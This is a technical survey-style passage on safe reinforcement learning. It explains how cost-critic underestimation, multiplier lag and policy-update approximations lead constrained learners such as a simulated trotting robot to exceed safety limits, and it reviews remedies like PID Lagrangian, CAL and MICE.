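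Fan and colleagues' theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and they caution that it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy about as good as the best one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) assume in their analysis that the best policy lies strictly inside the limit, but they allow it to lie arbitrarily close, which for an engineer is hardly different from lying on the limit.

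The effect of a small policy error depends on whether the best policy lies at a peak in return or on the boundary of a constraint. Suppose that at a speed of v metres per second the robot earns a return of 100 − 100(v − 1)² at a cost of 50v. Without a constraint, the best speed is 1, and a policy that is 0.05 too fast or too slow loses only 0.25 of return because the curve is flat at the top. With a cost threshold of 25, the best speed is 0.5, which gives a return of 75. A policy that is 0.05 too fast now has a cost of 27.5, which breaks the limit, but its return rises to 79.75, so maximising return would not correct the error.

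A policy whose target cost is exactly the limit will exceed it about half the time if errors are equally likely in either direction. Fan and colleagues' algorithm uses this target, and one term of its update is designed to raise the cost of a policy that is well inside the limit. This recovers return that a more cautious method would give up, but it guarantees only that the cost approaches the limit d, possibly from above. A robot that must keep its cost below 25 throughout training therefore needs a target lower than 25.

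### One failure among many updates

An engineer who wants a high return can keep the best policy that training produced and delete the others. Safety during training depends on the worst one. Suppose each update has an independent 1% chance of producing a policy that exceeds the threshold. Over 200 updates, the chance of at least one such policy is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

By the same arithmetic, repeated updates make a high return more likely. If each update had an independent 1% chance of producing an excellent gait, the engineer would have an 87% chance of getting at least one. To keep the chance of any violation to 5%, the chance of a violation on each update would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

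Successive policies resemble each other, so their failures are not independent. If all 200 passed or failed together, the chance of a violation would be 1%. The union bound does not require independence, but here it gives 200%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The true risk could be anywhere from 1% upwards, and an engineer would need to know how the failures are related to narrow that range.

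Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the stricter demand into their definition of the problem. Wendl and colleagues see this as the heart of the matter, because a learner may perform poorly for a while but may not be unsafe for a while. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, ask for one probability that covers all K episodes:

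Pr(J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

Their algorithm keeps an error bar for each action in each state. The width of the error bar is proportional to

√(log(16 S² A H K / δ) / n),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and n the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state at the same step of earlier episodes. K appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 states, 10 actions, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, going from one episode to 200 widens the error bars by about 10%.

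A learner with valid error bars can therefore cover 200 policies with little more data than it needs for one. This makes the demand on every policy seem less strict than it did from the 87% figure alone. But ordinary neural-network critics lack valid error bars, so each of their 200 updates is another chance to fail.

### Safety before the first data

The learner must run its first policy, π_0, before it has any data for computing error bars. Two robots might look identical even though one has weak gears in its front legs and the other in its hind legs. Gait A has a constraint cost of 10 on the first robot and 60 on the second, while gait B has a constraint cost of 60 on the first and 10 on the second. The learner cannot tell which robot it controls.

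Whichever gait the learner runs first, the cost is 60 on one of the two robots. If it chooses at random, with any probabilities, the expected costs on the two robots add up to 70, so the expected cost is at least 35 on one of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a cost of 25 or less on both robots in the first episode, however well it learns later. If only return mattered, the learner could try each gait a few times and keep the better one, and only a few episodes would have poor returns.

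Vignola and colleagues therefore call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", meaning that the problem has no solution without added assumptions. The usual assumption is a starting policy known to be safe. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, consider this assumption realistic because many machines already run under a controller that is safe but not especially good. The starting policy's cost should also be clearly below d, or the learner has no room to change the policy.

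Liu and colleagues' algorithm shows one way to use that room. Suppose an engineer knows that the gentle gait costs 10, and the threshold is 25. The robot repeats the gentle gait until a pessimistic estimate of its cost, with the error bars added, falls below 17.5, halfway between 10 and 25. From then on, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return among those with a pessimistic cost of at most 25. Using optimistic estimates of return favours policies the robot has not tried much. As new data narrow the error bars, more policies qualify.

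When the limit applies to every state, the robot needs more than a safe start. Yang and colleagues prove that once the robot has explored everything its current model shows to be safe, it can go further only if data from inside the safe region reduce the uncertainty outside it. This requires some continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Vignola and colleagues start from a rough model with a bounded error, and assume that at least one policy would stay below d by a fixed margin even if the model's error were as large as the bound allows.

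Any of these assumptions can be false. If a starting policy from a simulator has a constraint cost of 28 on the real robot, the guarantee fails in the first episode. Relying on prior knowledge still requires somebody to find out what is safe before training, through bench tests, calculations or years of experience with an older controller.

### When the threshold is easy to meet

A legged robot can usually stay safe by standing still, which overloads no joints, needs no training, and uses none of the allowance of 25. But Yang and colleagues argue that a safe region is practically useless if it is too small for the robot to do any task. A moving robot also cannot always stop safely, and Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method as restrictive because it relies on an emergency stop that works in any state.

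If the limit is on average cost, however, standing still is more useful than this answer suggests. No episode can cost more than 1,000. Suppose that before each episode the robot randomly chooses whether to move, trying a completely unknown gait with probability 1 in 40 and otherwise standing still. Its expected cost is at most 1,000 / 40 = 25, so it meets the constraint without knowing anything about the gait. A known safe policy can therefore make an otherwise impossible problem solvable, but learning would be very slow because the robot would move in only about six of 250 episodes. In those six episodes, it could still overload its joints at every step.

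Plenty of slack makes the problem easier still. With a threshold of 500, none of the three gaits would come near the limit, an error of 4 would not matter, and the task would be ordinary maximisation of return. Theorems for small problems support this. Huang and colleagues show that a learner with a safe starting policy and some slack needs hardly more data than one without constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that learning a final policy with zero violation takes more data as the slack shrinks.

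A strict limit can help a learner. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study a damage budget that no episode may exceed. They argue that safe policies are easy to find under such a limit, and that ruling out unsafe actions leaves a smaller set to search.

One of their examples also shows why finding a safe policy isn't enough. A learner can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a damage budget of 25, the best policy goes left 25 times and then right. A policy that doesn't track past damage is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if it always goes right, which earns the least reward.

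It is also too simple to say that return counts only at the end. Wendl and colleagues measure it throughout training with the cumulative regret, which adds up how far each policy falls short of the best permitted policy π*:

R(N) = [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_1)] + … + [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_N)].

Suppose the best permitted return is 95, and the first five of 50 policies earn 60 while the rest earn 95. The total regret is 5 × 35 = 175, or 3.5 per policy, and the average falls towards zero if the robot keeps earning 95. But if the rule is that J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k, a single policy above d breaks it, and later policies cannot make up for that.

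Some work on safety allows an episode below the threshold to offset an earlier one above it. When no safe starting policy is available, for example, Liu and colleagues settle for a limit on the total violation, which they measure in this way.

A designer can also set a minimum for the return. Liu and colleagues mention conservative bandits, simple repeated-choice problems in which, throughout learning, the learner's total reward must stay above a fixed percentage of what a known baseline policy would have earned. The learner depends on the baseline much as a safe learner depends on a safe starting policy.

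The difficulty comes from having to stay safe and improve the robot's gait before anyone knows what costs its movements will incur, rather than from the cost signal itself. A robot that doesn't have to improve can often stay safe by standing still, and if safety doesn't matter, it can fall over until it learns. If an engineer knows exactly how the robot responds to every action, and the problem is small enough, Altman's linear program finds a safe and efficient policy before the robot moves.

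## How approximation error makes unsafe behaviour look safe

In practice, a cost critic's errors let unsafe gaits through more often than they rule out safe ones. The errors may be random at first, but the policy update then moves towards actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the trotting robot can take ten actions in some state, and each would lead to 30 overloaded steps. The critic's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A learner trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate averages about 22.3, which is below the threshold of 25, although the action still costs 30. The gap grows with the number of actions:

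| Actions to choose from | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 16% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 29% |
| 10 | 22.3 | 82% |
| 100 | 17.5 | almost 100% |

The result goes back to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz. With Q(a) for the true cost of action a and ε_a for the error in its estimate, it says that

E[min over a of (Q(a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q(a).

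To prove this, let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for a*, which on average equals the true cost of a*. So the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the true cost of a*. The errors must average zero, but they need not be independent or normally distributed.

The size of the gap depends on the true costs. If one action costs 10 and the other nine cost 30, the first action nearly always has the lowest estimate, and that estimate averages very close to 10. The bias is largest when many actions cost about the same. It is smaller when the critic's errors are similar for similar actions, as they tend to be with neural networks, because the errors then vary less from one action to another.

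A robot with twelve joints does not pick from a list of ten actions. Its policy is a neural network, and each update shifts the network towards actions with a lower estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, extend the argument to this case by borrowing from TD3, an off-policy algorithm of 2018. Imagine two small updates from the same starting policy. One uses the true costs and produces π, and the other uses the critic's estimates and produces π̂. Then

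estimated cost of π̂ ≤ estimated cost of π ≤ true cost of π ≤ true cost of π̂.

The first inequality holds because the update to π̂ lowered the estimated cost as far as it could, and the last because the update to π did the same for the true cost. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. If it holds, the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy that runs on the robot. Several remedies work by raising the critic's estimates enough that the assumption fails and this conclusion no longer follows.

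Wu and colleagues point out that the update pushes the policy towards low cost estimates only while the multiplier λ is above zero, which is when the learner has had trouble staying within its cost limit. The update also favours actions whose reward the reward critic overestimates, which makes the problem worse.

### How the error spreads through an episode

Temporal-difference learning carries the error back to earlier steps, and the policy adds a little more error at each one by selecting actions that look safe.

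Very small errors are enough to make unsafe behaviour look safe. If choosing actions this way lowers the estimate by 0.004 overloaded steps at each time step, the estimate at the start of a 1,000-step episode is 4 overloaded steps too low. Independent errors of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.004 × √1,000, or 0.13.

Running the policy corrects some of these errors. If the robot takes an action with a low estimate and overloads a joint, the critic raises that estimate. But the correction comes after the violation, and the next update may find another action with a low estimate. When an estimate is too high, the robot avoids the action and gathers no data to correct it. Gao and colleagues note that avoiding the action also limits how far the overestimate spreads, because the critic seldom uses an avoided action's estimate to update its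 estimates for other steps.

Off-policy data make the original errors larger. If the current policy would take an action that no earlier policy took in a similar pose, the replay buffer has no data for checking the critic's estimate. In the ten-action example, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 10 lowers the average lowest estimate from 22.3 to 14.6.

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proves an upper bound on the error in estimating a policy's cost from recorded data. The bound grows in proportion to √β, where β measures how much more likely a state and action can be under new policies than in the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound also multiplies the error in fitting the data by about 1,000, which makes it far too loose to serve as a safety margin.

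### Where the multiplier settles

One wrong estimate changes λ by a small amount, but a persistent error changes where training ends. Write Ĵ_C for the estimated cost and suppose it is always too low by b, so that Ĵ_C = J_C − b. When λ is above zero, it stops changing only if the estimated cost equals the threshold, Ĵ_C = d. Substituting J_C − b for Ĵ_C gives

J_C = d + b.

With a threshold of 25 overloaded steps per episode and a critic that underestimates the cost by 4, the robot settles at 29. If the policy's true cost is 27, the estimate is 23, so λ falls and the next policies load the joints more heavily. If the true cost is 31, the estimate is 27 and λ rises. More training does not help, because the updates push the cost back towards 29 from either side.

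Learners often oscillate instead of settling, but the result still holds on average. If λ starts and ends a stretch of training at the same value and stays above zero in between, its rises and falls cancel. The average of Ĵ_C over that stretch is then exactly d, and the average true cost is d plus the average of b. If the limit is so loose that λ falls to zero and stays there, the derivation no longer applies, but the true cost can still be as high as d + b.

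A similar sum appears in a theorem by Le and colleagues for learning from a fixed set of records. With high probability, the final policy's true cost is at most the threshold plus two terms. The first shrinks as the algorithm allows larger multipliers, and the second is the error in evaluating the policy. The second term corresponds to b, although the theorem gives only an upper limit on the true cost, not the value at which training settles.

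The experiments show that b can be small. The algorithm trains a separate critic to evaluate each new policy. On an 8-by-8 grid with holes, it learned from 5,000 recorded episodes and always kept the chance of falling in to 0.1 or less. In a simulated car race with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane, its policies broke the braking limit for the first few rounds and then met both limits. Several popular methods for evaluating a policy from the same racing data were much less accurate than the critic.

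### Checking critics against measured costs

An experimenter can test whether critics underestimate cost in practice by stopping training, running the current policy for many episodes, and comparing the average cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024 with SAC-Lag, the off-policy method with a multiplier, using 100 episodes for each comparison. In both of the simulated tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did badly at staying within its cost limit.

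Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes per comparison. PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier more steadily. Both critics' estimates were consistently well below the measured cost during training, in several simulated environments. Fresh rollouts therefore do not prevent underestimation, although old data may make it worse. Gao and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not tabulate values for b.

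The number of episodes matters because the measured average also has an error. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 15, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.5, and an average over 1,000 has one of about 0.5. Either is small enough to detect a b of 4. However, 1,000 episodes of the trotting robot take a million steps, four times as many as its whole training run, so the check is practical only in simulation.

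These comparisons show that underestimation and violations occur together, but they do not prove that underestimation causes the violations. The sum d + b also does not apply directly to CPO, which starts from the measured cost of the current policy and uses the critic only to predict the change. Experiments that correct the estimate and then count violations are better evidence of a cause.

### Setting the multiplier from measured costs

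The simplest correction is to leave the critic unchanged but stop using it to update λ. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) adopted this correction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* because the usual method had failed. Their learner, Safe SLAC, controls simulated robots from camera images, which often lack some of the information needed to judge a risk. Earlier work had set λ from the critic's average prediction over states in the replay buffer. In Safe SLAC's tasks, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the learner from finding safe policies, and TD3's techniques for reducing bias did not fix it.

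Safe SLAC therefore updates λ from the undiscounted cost that the robot actually incurs in each training episode. If the true cost is 29 and the critic estimates 25, λ now rises, and it stops rising only when the measured cost averages 25. The policy still uses the critic to learn which actions to avoid, so the critic's errors can slow learning or push the policy update in the wrong direction, but a constant error no longer changes the average cost at which λ stops rising.

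Hogewind and colleagues tested this on six navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three training runs per task. Safe SLAC reached a safe policy in nearly all tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot, whose average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the step size for λ made that robot much safer but reduced its return. In another task, where the robot had to push a box that blocked its view, the policy was safe but hardly improved at pushing.

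The method does little for the earliest policies. Before learning starts, Safe SLAC fills its replay buffer with 60,000 steps of random actions, and nothing keeps those steps within the budget. Measured costs are also available only when an episode ends, and they vary between episodes.

More recent algorithms also use critics to estimate costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses critics that predict a range of possible costs, and adjusts its multiplier according to the risk that actually occurs. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) describes two estimates for training with many simulated copies, one that adds up the sampled costs and one that averages the critic's values over sampled states. It also bounds the error due to limited sampling and tightens the constraint to allow for it. A larger sample reduces that error but leaves any bias in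 the critic unchanged.

### Adding a margin where critics disagree

A second remedy raises the estimate itself. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting each from different random weights. Where the data are plentiful the critics should agree, and where the data are thin they should differ. The algorithm then uses an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true cost will probably not exceed:

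upper bound = average of the estimates + k × standard deviation of the estimates.

Suppose six critics estimate the cost of a gait as 18, 22, 22, 24, 28 and 30. The average is 24, so the gait seems to meet a threshold of 25. The standard deviation is 4, so the upper bound (the average plus k standard deviations) is 26 with k = 0.5 and 32 with k = 2, and the gait fails in both cases.

The same algebra as before shows what the margin does to the final cost. If the average reads low by b and the standard deviation is s, the multiplier settles where

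J_C = d + b − k × s.

With b = 4 and s = 4, the true cost is 29 for k = 0, 27 for k = 0.5, 25 for k = 1 and 21 for k = 2. A designer would like to choose k = b / s, but nobody knows b during training, and the critics' disagreement, s, is only a stand-in for it. If all six critics learn the same mistake from the same data, s is small and the margin hardly helps. Wu and colleagues saw something like this in a task where a simulated robot had to press the right button. Early in training, the upper bound did not overestimate the cost. They attributed this to costs being rare and therefore hard to learn.

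A margin also shuts out some policies that meet the real limit. To win these back, Wu and colleagues combine it with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for the squared distance from the threshold. Its effect is to replace λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + m × (upper bound − d)),

where m is a positive constant, 10 in most of their tasks. If λ is 9 and the upper bound is 26, the policy update uses a multiplier of 19. If the bound is 24.5, it uses 4. The penalty thus reacts at once when the policy crosses the threshold and eases off when it returns, without waiting for λ to change over many updates.

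Wu and colleagues call the combined method the conservative augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. Its two parts reinforce each other. A steadier policy collects more data of the same kind, and the critics' estimates converge on those data, so s and the margin both shrink. In both tasks where they tracked this, the critics' disagreement decayed towards zero and the upper bound approached the measured cost. Once the margin disappears, it no longer corrects any error the critics share, but little shared error seems to have remained in these tasks.

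Removing the margin by setting k to 0 caused many more violations, and in two of the test tasks the learner never found a policy that met the limit. Since nothing else changed, this is fairly direct evidence that underestimation causes violations. Setting k too high reduced the return. Removing the squared penalty made the cost and the return swing widely, while a very large penalty slowed the improvement in return.

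CAL's other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It uses four or six cost critics and usually makes 20 updates per environment step. Giving the competing off-policy methods more updates raised their returns but did not help them meet their limits.

The only test of CAL outside simulation was in advertising. A platform placed bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks and could change its policy only once a week, much as a robot runs a fixed policy between updates. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. CAL's violation rate was still high, at 18.2% in the third week and 17.3% in the fourth, but it was lower than the 20.9% and 19.5% for the best of four other methods. CAL also brought in more than twice the other methods' payments.

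Other researchers have used variations of this idea. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) finds the same tendency to underestimate when learning from records alone, and uses an upper bound from several critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates, so that one low estimate cannot make an action look safe. In the example with six critics, this rule would give 30. The paper calls its rule a heuristic, which is fair because the four critics can all be wrong together.

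*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) suggests that using more cost critics does not fully explain the results of its algorithm, ALGD. Adding critics made the cost estimate steadier, but ALGD already behaved safely with one. The competing methods also had six cost critics each, and ALGD still did better in every task. According to Li and colleagues (2026), most off-policy methods with a multiplier still break their constraints because they underestimate cost.

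### Adding cost near remembered unsafe states

An upper confidence bound raises the estimate wherever critics disagree, whether or not there is any danger. The method that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises it near states that have already proved unsafe. After each round of rollouts, the algorithm stores the states in which the robot incurred a cost. It then compares every new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory and computes an intrinsic cost, an extra cost that the algorithm adds to the one the designer defined:

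intrinsic cost = √(sum over the ten neighbours of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

If all ten neighbours are at a distance of 0.1, each contributes 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09, and the intrinsic cost is about 0.95. At a distance of 1 it is only 0.10. For the trotting robot, a pose close to several earlier hard landings would get a large extra cost, and an unfamiliar pose would get almost none. The algorithm rescales these values and adds them, multiplied by a weight w, to the target towards which the critic corrects its estimate:

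target = cost of this step + w × intrinsic cost + γ × estimate at the next step.

MICE adjusts the weight w according to the critic's error. It estimates the true cost by adding up discounted costs along recent rollouts, then raises w if the critic underestimates that cost and lowers w if it overestimates. Suppose w is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the intrinsic cost is 0.95. An underestimate of 4 raises w by 0.1 × 4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, to 0.92, and an overestimate of 4 lowers it to about 0.08. A further factor shrinks w as updates accumulate, so the added cost eventually disappears.

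Gao and colleagues prove that the critic then converges to the true values, but their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that has to stay safe cannot try every action, so the proof has little bearing on hardware.

Gao and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They combined MICE with both CPO and PID Lagrangian and tested it on four navigation and four running tasks, training for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and six runs per method. MICE reduced violations substantially compared with the methods it was built on, with similar or better return. In the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error was close to zero, while the other methods' critics still underestimated cost.

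They also tried a correction that needs less computation, modelled on TD3, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. It reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but didn't remove it, and MICE had fewer violations and higher returns. They suggest the two critics' errors remain too similar for one to correct the other.

MICE must search its memory for every training state, and using more neighbours made policies safer but took longer. It also cannot identify a danger the robot has not yet encountered. This is tolerable under a limit of 25 per episode, because the permitted overloads supply the first entries in the memory. But if a single violation would strip a gear, the memory would get its first entry only after the damage was done. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records when unsafe states are hard to sample. They also concede that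 the cost signal, which was free of noise in their simulations, may be noisy in real applications.

### The price of reading high

Deliberately overestimating cost can reduce violations but also lower return. With k = 2 in the earlier example, the robot ends at 21 overloaded steps and gives up part of an allowance it could safely use. *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that its upper bound narrows the choice of policies. Hogewind and colleagues criticise LAMBDA, an earlier method that trains on the worst of several predicted costs, for the same reason. In one task, LAMBDA's return stopped improving while part of its cost budget was unused. Safe SLAC needed about 40% more steps to reach the same return, but then kept improving.

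The effect of overestimation depends on which states are overestimated, which the objection overlooks. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the intrinsic cost in MICE with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants lowered the return, and 5 led to more violations than 3, although it should have led to fewer if adding more cost were enough to make the policy cautious. Gao and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and it may partly be chance, but MICE did better than all three constants. A constant raises the estimates for safe and unsafe states equally, so their order doesn't change. An extra cost near hard landings changes which actions have low estimated costs, so the policy can avoid those landings and keep the rest of its gait.

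Comparisons of return can also be misleading. In one of the running tasks, PID Lagrangian earned more return than MICE but exceeded the limit on speed-related cost. If the limit is 25 and a robot settles at a true cost of 29 because its critic underestimates cost, the robot earns extra return by exceeding the limit. Correcting the critic removes only that extra return, unless the correction pushes the true cost below 25, where the robot starts to lose return it was allowed to earn.

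How much return a learner loses therefore depends on whether the margin shrinks as the critic improves. A fixed margin reduces return for as long as the robot runs. In CAL and MICE the correction fades during training, so most of the loss comes early, when the estimates are worst. A robot that must stay within its limit from the first update cannot avoid that early loss, because it has to allow for an error it does not yet have the data to measure.

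## Why policy updates end above the threshold

Correcting a biased cost critic removes the error b from the sum d + b, but the learner can still exceed d. Even when every cost estimate is right on average, the multiplier λ responds only to costs the robot has already incurred, and each policy update relies on a prediction about a policy the robot has never run. Either problem can take the trotting robot above 25 overloaded steps per episode.

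### A multiplier that reacts too late

To isolate the effect of delay, suppose the algorithm knows each policy's expected cost exactly. Each policy update lowers the cost by 4 for every unit λ is above 10, and raises it by 4 for every unit λ is below 10. The step size for λ is 0.1, λ starts at 10, and the first policy has an expected cost of 35.

| Policy | Cost, ordinary rule | λ after the rollouts, ordinary rule | Cost, with a proportional term |
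|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 35.0 |
| π_1 | 31.0 | 11.6 | 27.0 |
| π_2 | 24.6 | 11.6 | 21.4 |
| π_3 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| π_4 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 20.5 |
| π_5 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| π_6 | 19.7 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| π_7 | 26.2 | 8.5 | 26.5 |
| π_8 | 32.2 | 9.2 | 26.7 |
| π_9 | 35.4 | 10.3 | 26.1 |

With the ordinary rule, λ peaks when the cost has already fallen back to the threshold. A cost of 24.6 hardly lowers λ, so the next updates keep reducing the cost, to 14.8. λ reaches its lowest value, 8.4, just before the cost rises past the threshold again, so the cost climbs to 35.4. In this simple model the cost keeps oscillating by as much, and about half of the policies exceed the threshold.

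*Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a case of this lag. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. Under a primal-dual method, it roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, mainly because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, the constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier does not reliably solve the problem. In the same paper, a starting value of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its return. The multiplier may also have fallen again by the time a robot discovers a new and riskier way of moving.

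Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, took a remedy from control engineering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to the present error, to the sum of past errors and to the latest change. If the excess is J_C − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost).

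The ordinary rule uses only the middle term, with K_I equal to the step size η. The last column of the table adds a proportional term with K_P = 0.1. After π_0, the sum of past excesses raises λ by 1 as before, and the present excess of 10 raises it by another 1, so π_1 has a cost of 27 instead of 31. When the cost falls below 25, the proportional term turns negative and lowers λ immediately. The swings shrink, and the cost settles at 25. Six of the ten policies still exceed the limit, but none after π_0 exceeds it by more than 2.

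The derivative term acts even earlier. Between π_5 and π_6 in the ordinary run, the cost rises from 15.3 to 19.7, but λ keeps falling because the cost is still below the limit of 25. With K_D = 0.2, this rise of 4.4 would add about 0.9 to λ before any policy had crossed the limit.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO-Lag with a PID version of it on eight simulated tasks. At the easiest difficulty level, the PID version violated the limit less during training on every task where either method violated it. At the middle level, however, PPO-Lag finished training within the limit on all eight tasks, and the PID version on only four. PID damping reduces the swings around the threshold, but the threshold is still the target, so a policy that settles close to 25 can easily finish slightly above it.

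### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has run

CPO drops the slowly changing multiplier. At each update it calculates a new one from scratch, large enough for the new policy's predicted cost to meet the limit. The prediction is

predicted J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π_k. The average takes its actions from the new policy π but its states from the old policy π_k, because the robot has visited only those states. If the new policy makes the trotting robot lean forward slightly, each action may look harmless from the upright poses in the data. But after a few steps the robot is in leaning poses that the old policy rarely reached, where it lands harder.

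For very small updates the prediction is almost exact, since the states hardly change. For larger ones it can be too low even when every number in it is exact. Suppose the cost is 100v², where v is the robot's speed, and the limit is 25. At 0.3 metres per second the cost is 9 and the slope of the curve is 60, so a straight-line prediction reaches the limit at a speed of 0.567, where the true cost is 32.1. The next update, using the slope at the new speed, brings the cost down to 25.4, and the one after that to just over 25. Every policy after the first is over the limit because a tangent to a curve that bends upwards lies below the curve. If the curve bent the other way, the same method would stay under the limit. Joint loads may rise more and more steeply with speed, depending on the robot, and hard landings make this plausible.

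Smaller updates reduce how far the cost overshoots the limit. If no update may change the speed by more than 0.06, the robot speeds up gradually and first crosses the limit at a cost of 25.04. CPO similarly restricts how much each update can change the policy itself, a restriction called a trust region. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and requires the average divergence over visited states to be at most κ, typically 0.01. For a policy that adds independent, normally distributed noise to twelve joint commands, this value lets the average command of each joint shift by about 4% of the noise's standard deviation.

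*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that after such an update

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears twice because a discount factor of 0.99 makes about 100 steps count, and a changed action at any of them can alter the states at all the later ones. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is

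√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

A guarantee that allows an excess of 140 is useless to a designer whose threshold is 25, and the true comparison is worse because J_C in this formula is a discounted cost. On that scale, 25 overloads in 1,000 steps come to about 2.5, and a robot that overloads a joint at every step has a cost of only 100. The allowed excess is larger than that maximum, so the theorem rules out nothing with these values.

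The paper also gives an update that provably stays within the limit, provided the first policy does. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost as a penalty before comparing the sum with d. This slows learning because each step must be small. If the current policy is 1 below the limit on the discounted scale and the update leaves the predicted cost unchanged, the values above allow a divergence of about 0.0000005, about 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. Smaller updates also have a smaller ε_C, so the real ratio is less extreme, but the paper notes that the steps might be too small to use. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region to allow larger steps, but loses the strict guarantee.

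The version that runs on a computer departs further from the theory:

- It replaces the predicted return and cost with straight-line approximations in the network's parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It estimates all of these from a finite batch of rollouts.
- It solves the resulting equations approximately, because the exact solution would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.
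- It then shortens the proposed step until the sampled predictions meet both limits. This check uses the same old data, so it cannot detect a hard landing in a pose the robot has not yet reached.

Since these approximations can produce a policy over the limit, CPO includes a recovery step that ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. CPO also adds a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In the paper's experiments, this margin made up for almost all of the approximation error, and CPO came close to the limit even without it. The worst-case bound is therefore far more pessimistic than the typical result, at least on the simple tasks of 2017.

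### When violations cancel in an average

Suppose 50 policies alternate between costs of 35 and 15. Their average cost is exactly 25, yet every second policy violates the constraint. The two sums below separate these facts:

Σ(J_C(π_k) − d) = 25 × 10 − 25 × 10 = 0

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d) = 25 × 10 = 250.

In the first sum, a policy below the limit pays for one above it. The second counts only the excess.

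The ordinary multiplier rule controls only the first sum. Over a long run, the rises and falls of λ largely cancel, so as long as λ stays above zero and within some fixed range, the average excess shrinks towards zero, even if the excess varies widely from policy to policy. A proof that λ stays bounded therefore gives a guarantee about average cost, but not about the safety of any particular policy.

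Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) address this weakness in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They point out that existing guarantees for primal-dual learners let episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. Those guarantees covered a mixture, in which the robot picks one of the trained policies at random, but did not make the learning process safe. Their own algorithm guarantees that the total excess, counted without cancellation, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess tends to zero. Early policies may still exceed the limit, and the theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions.

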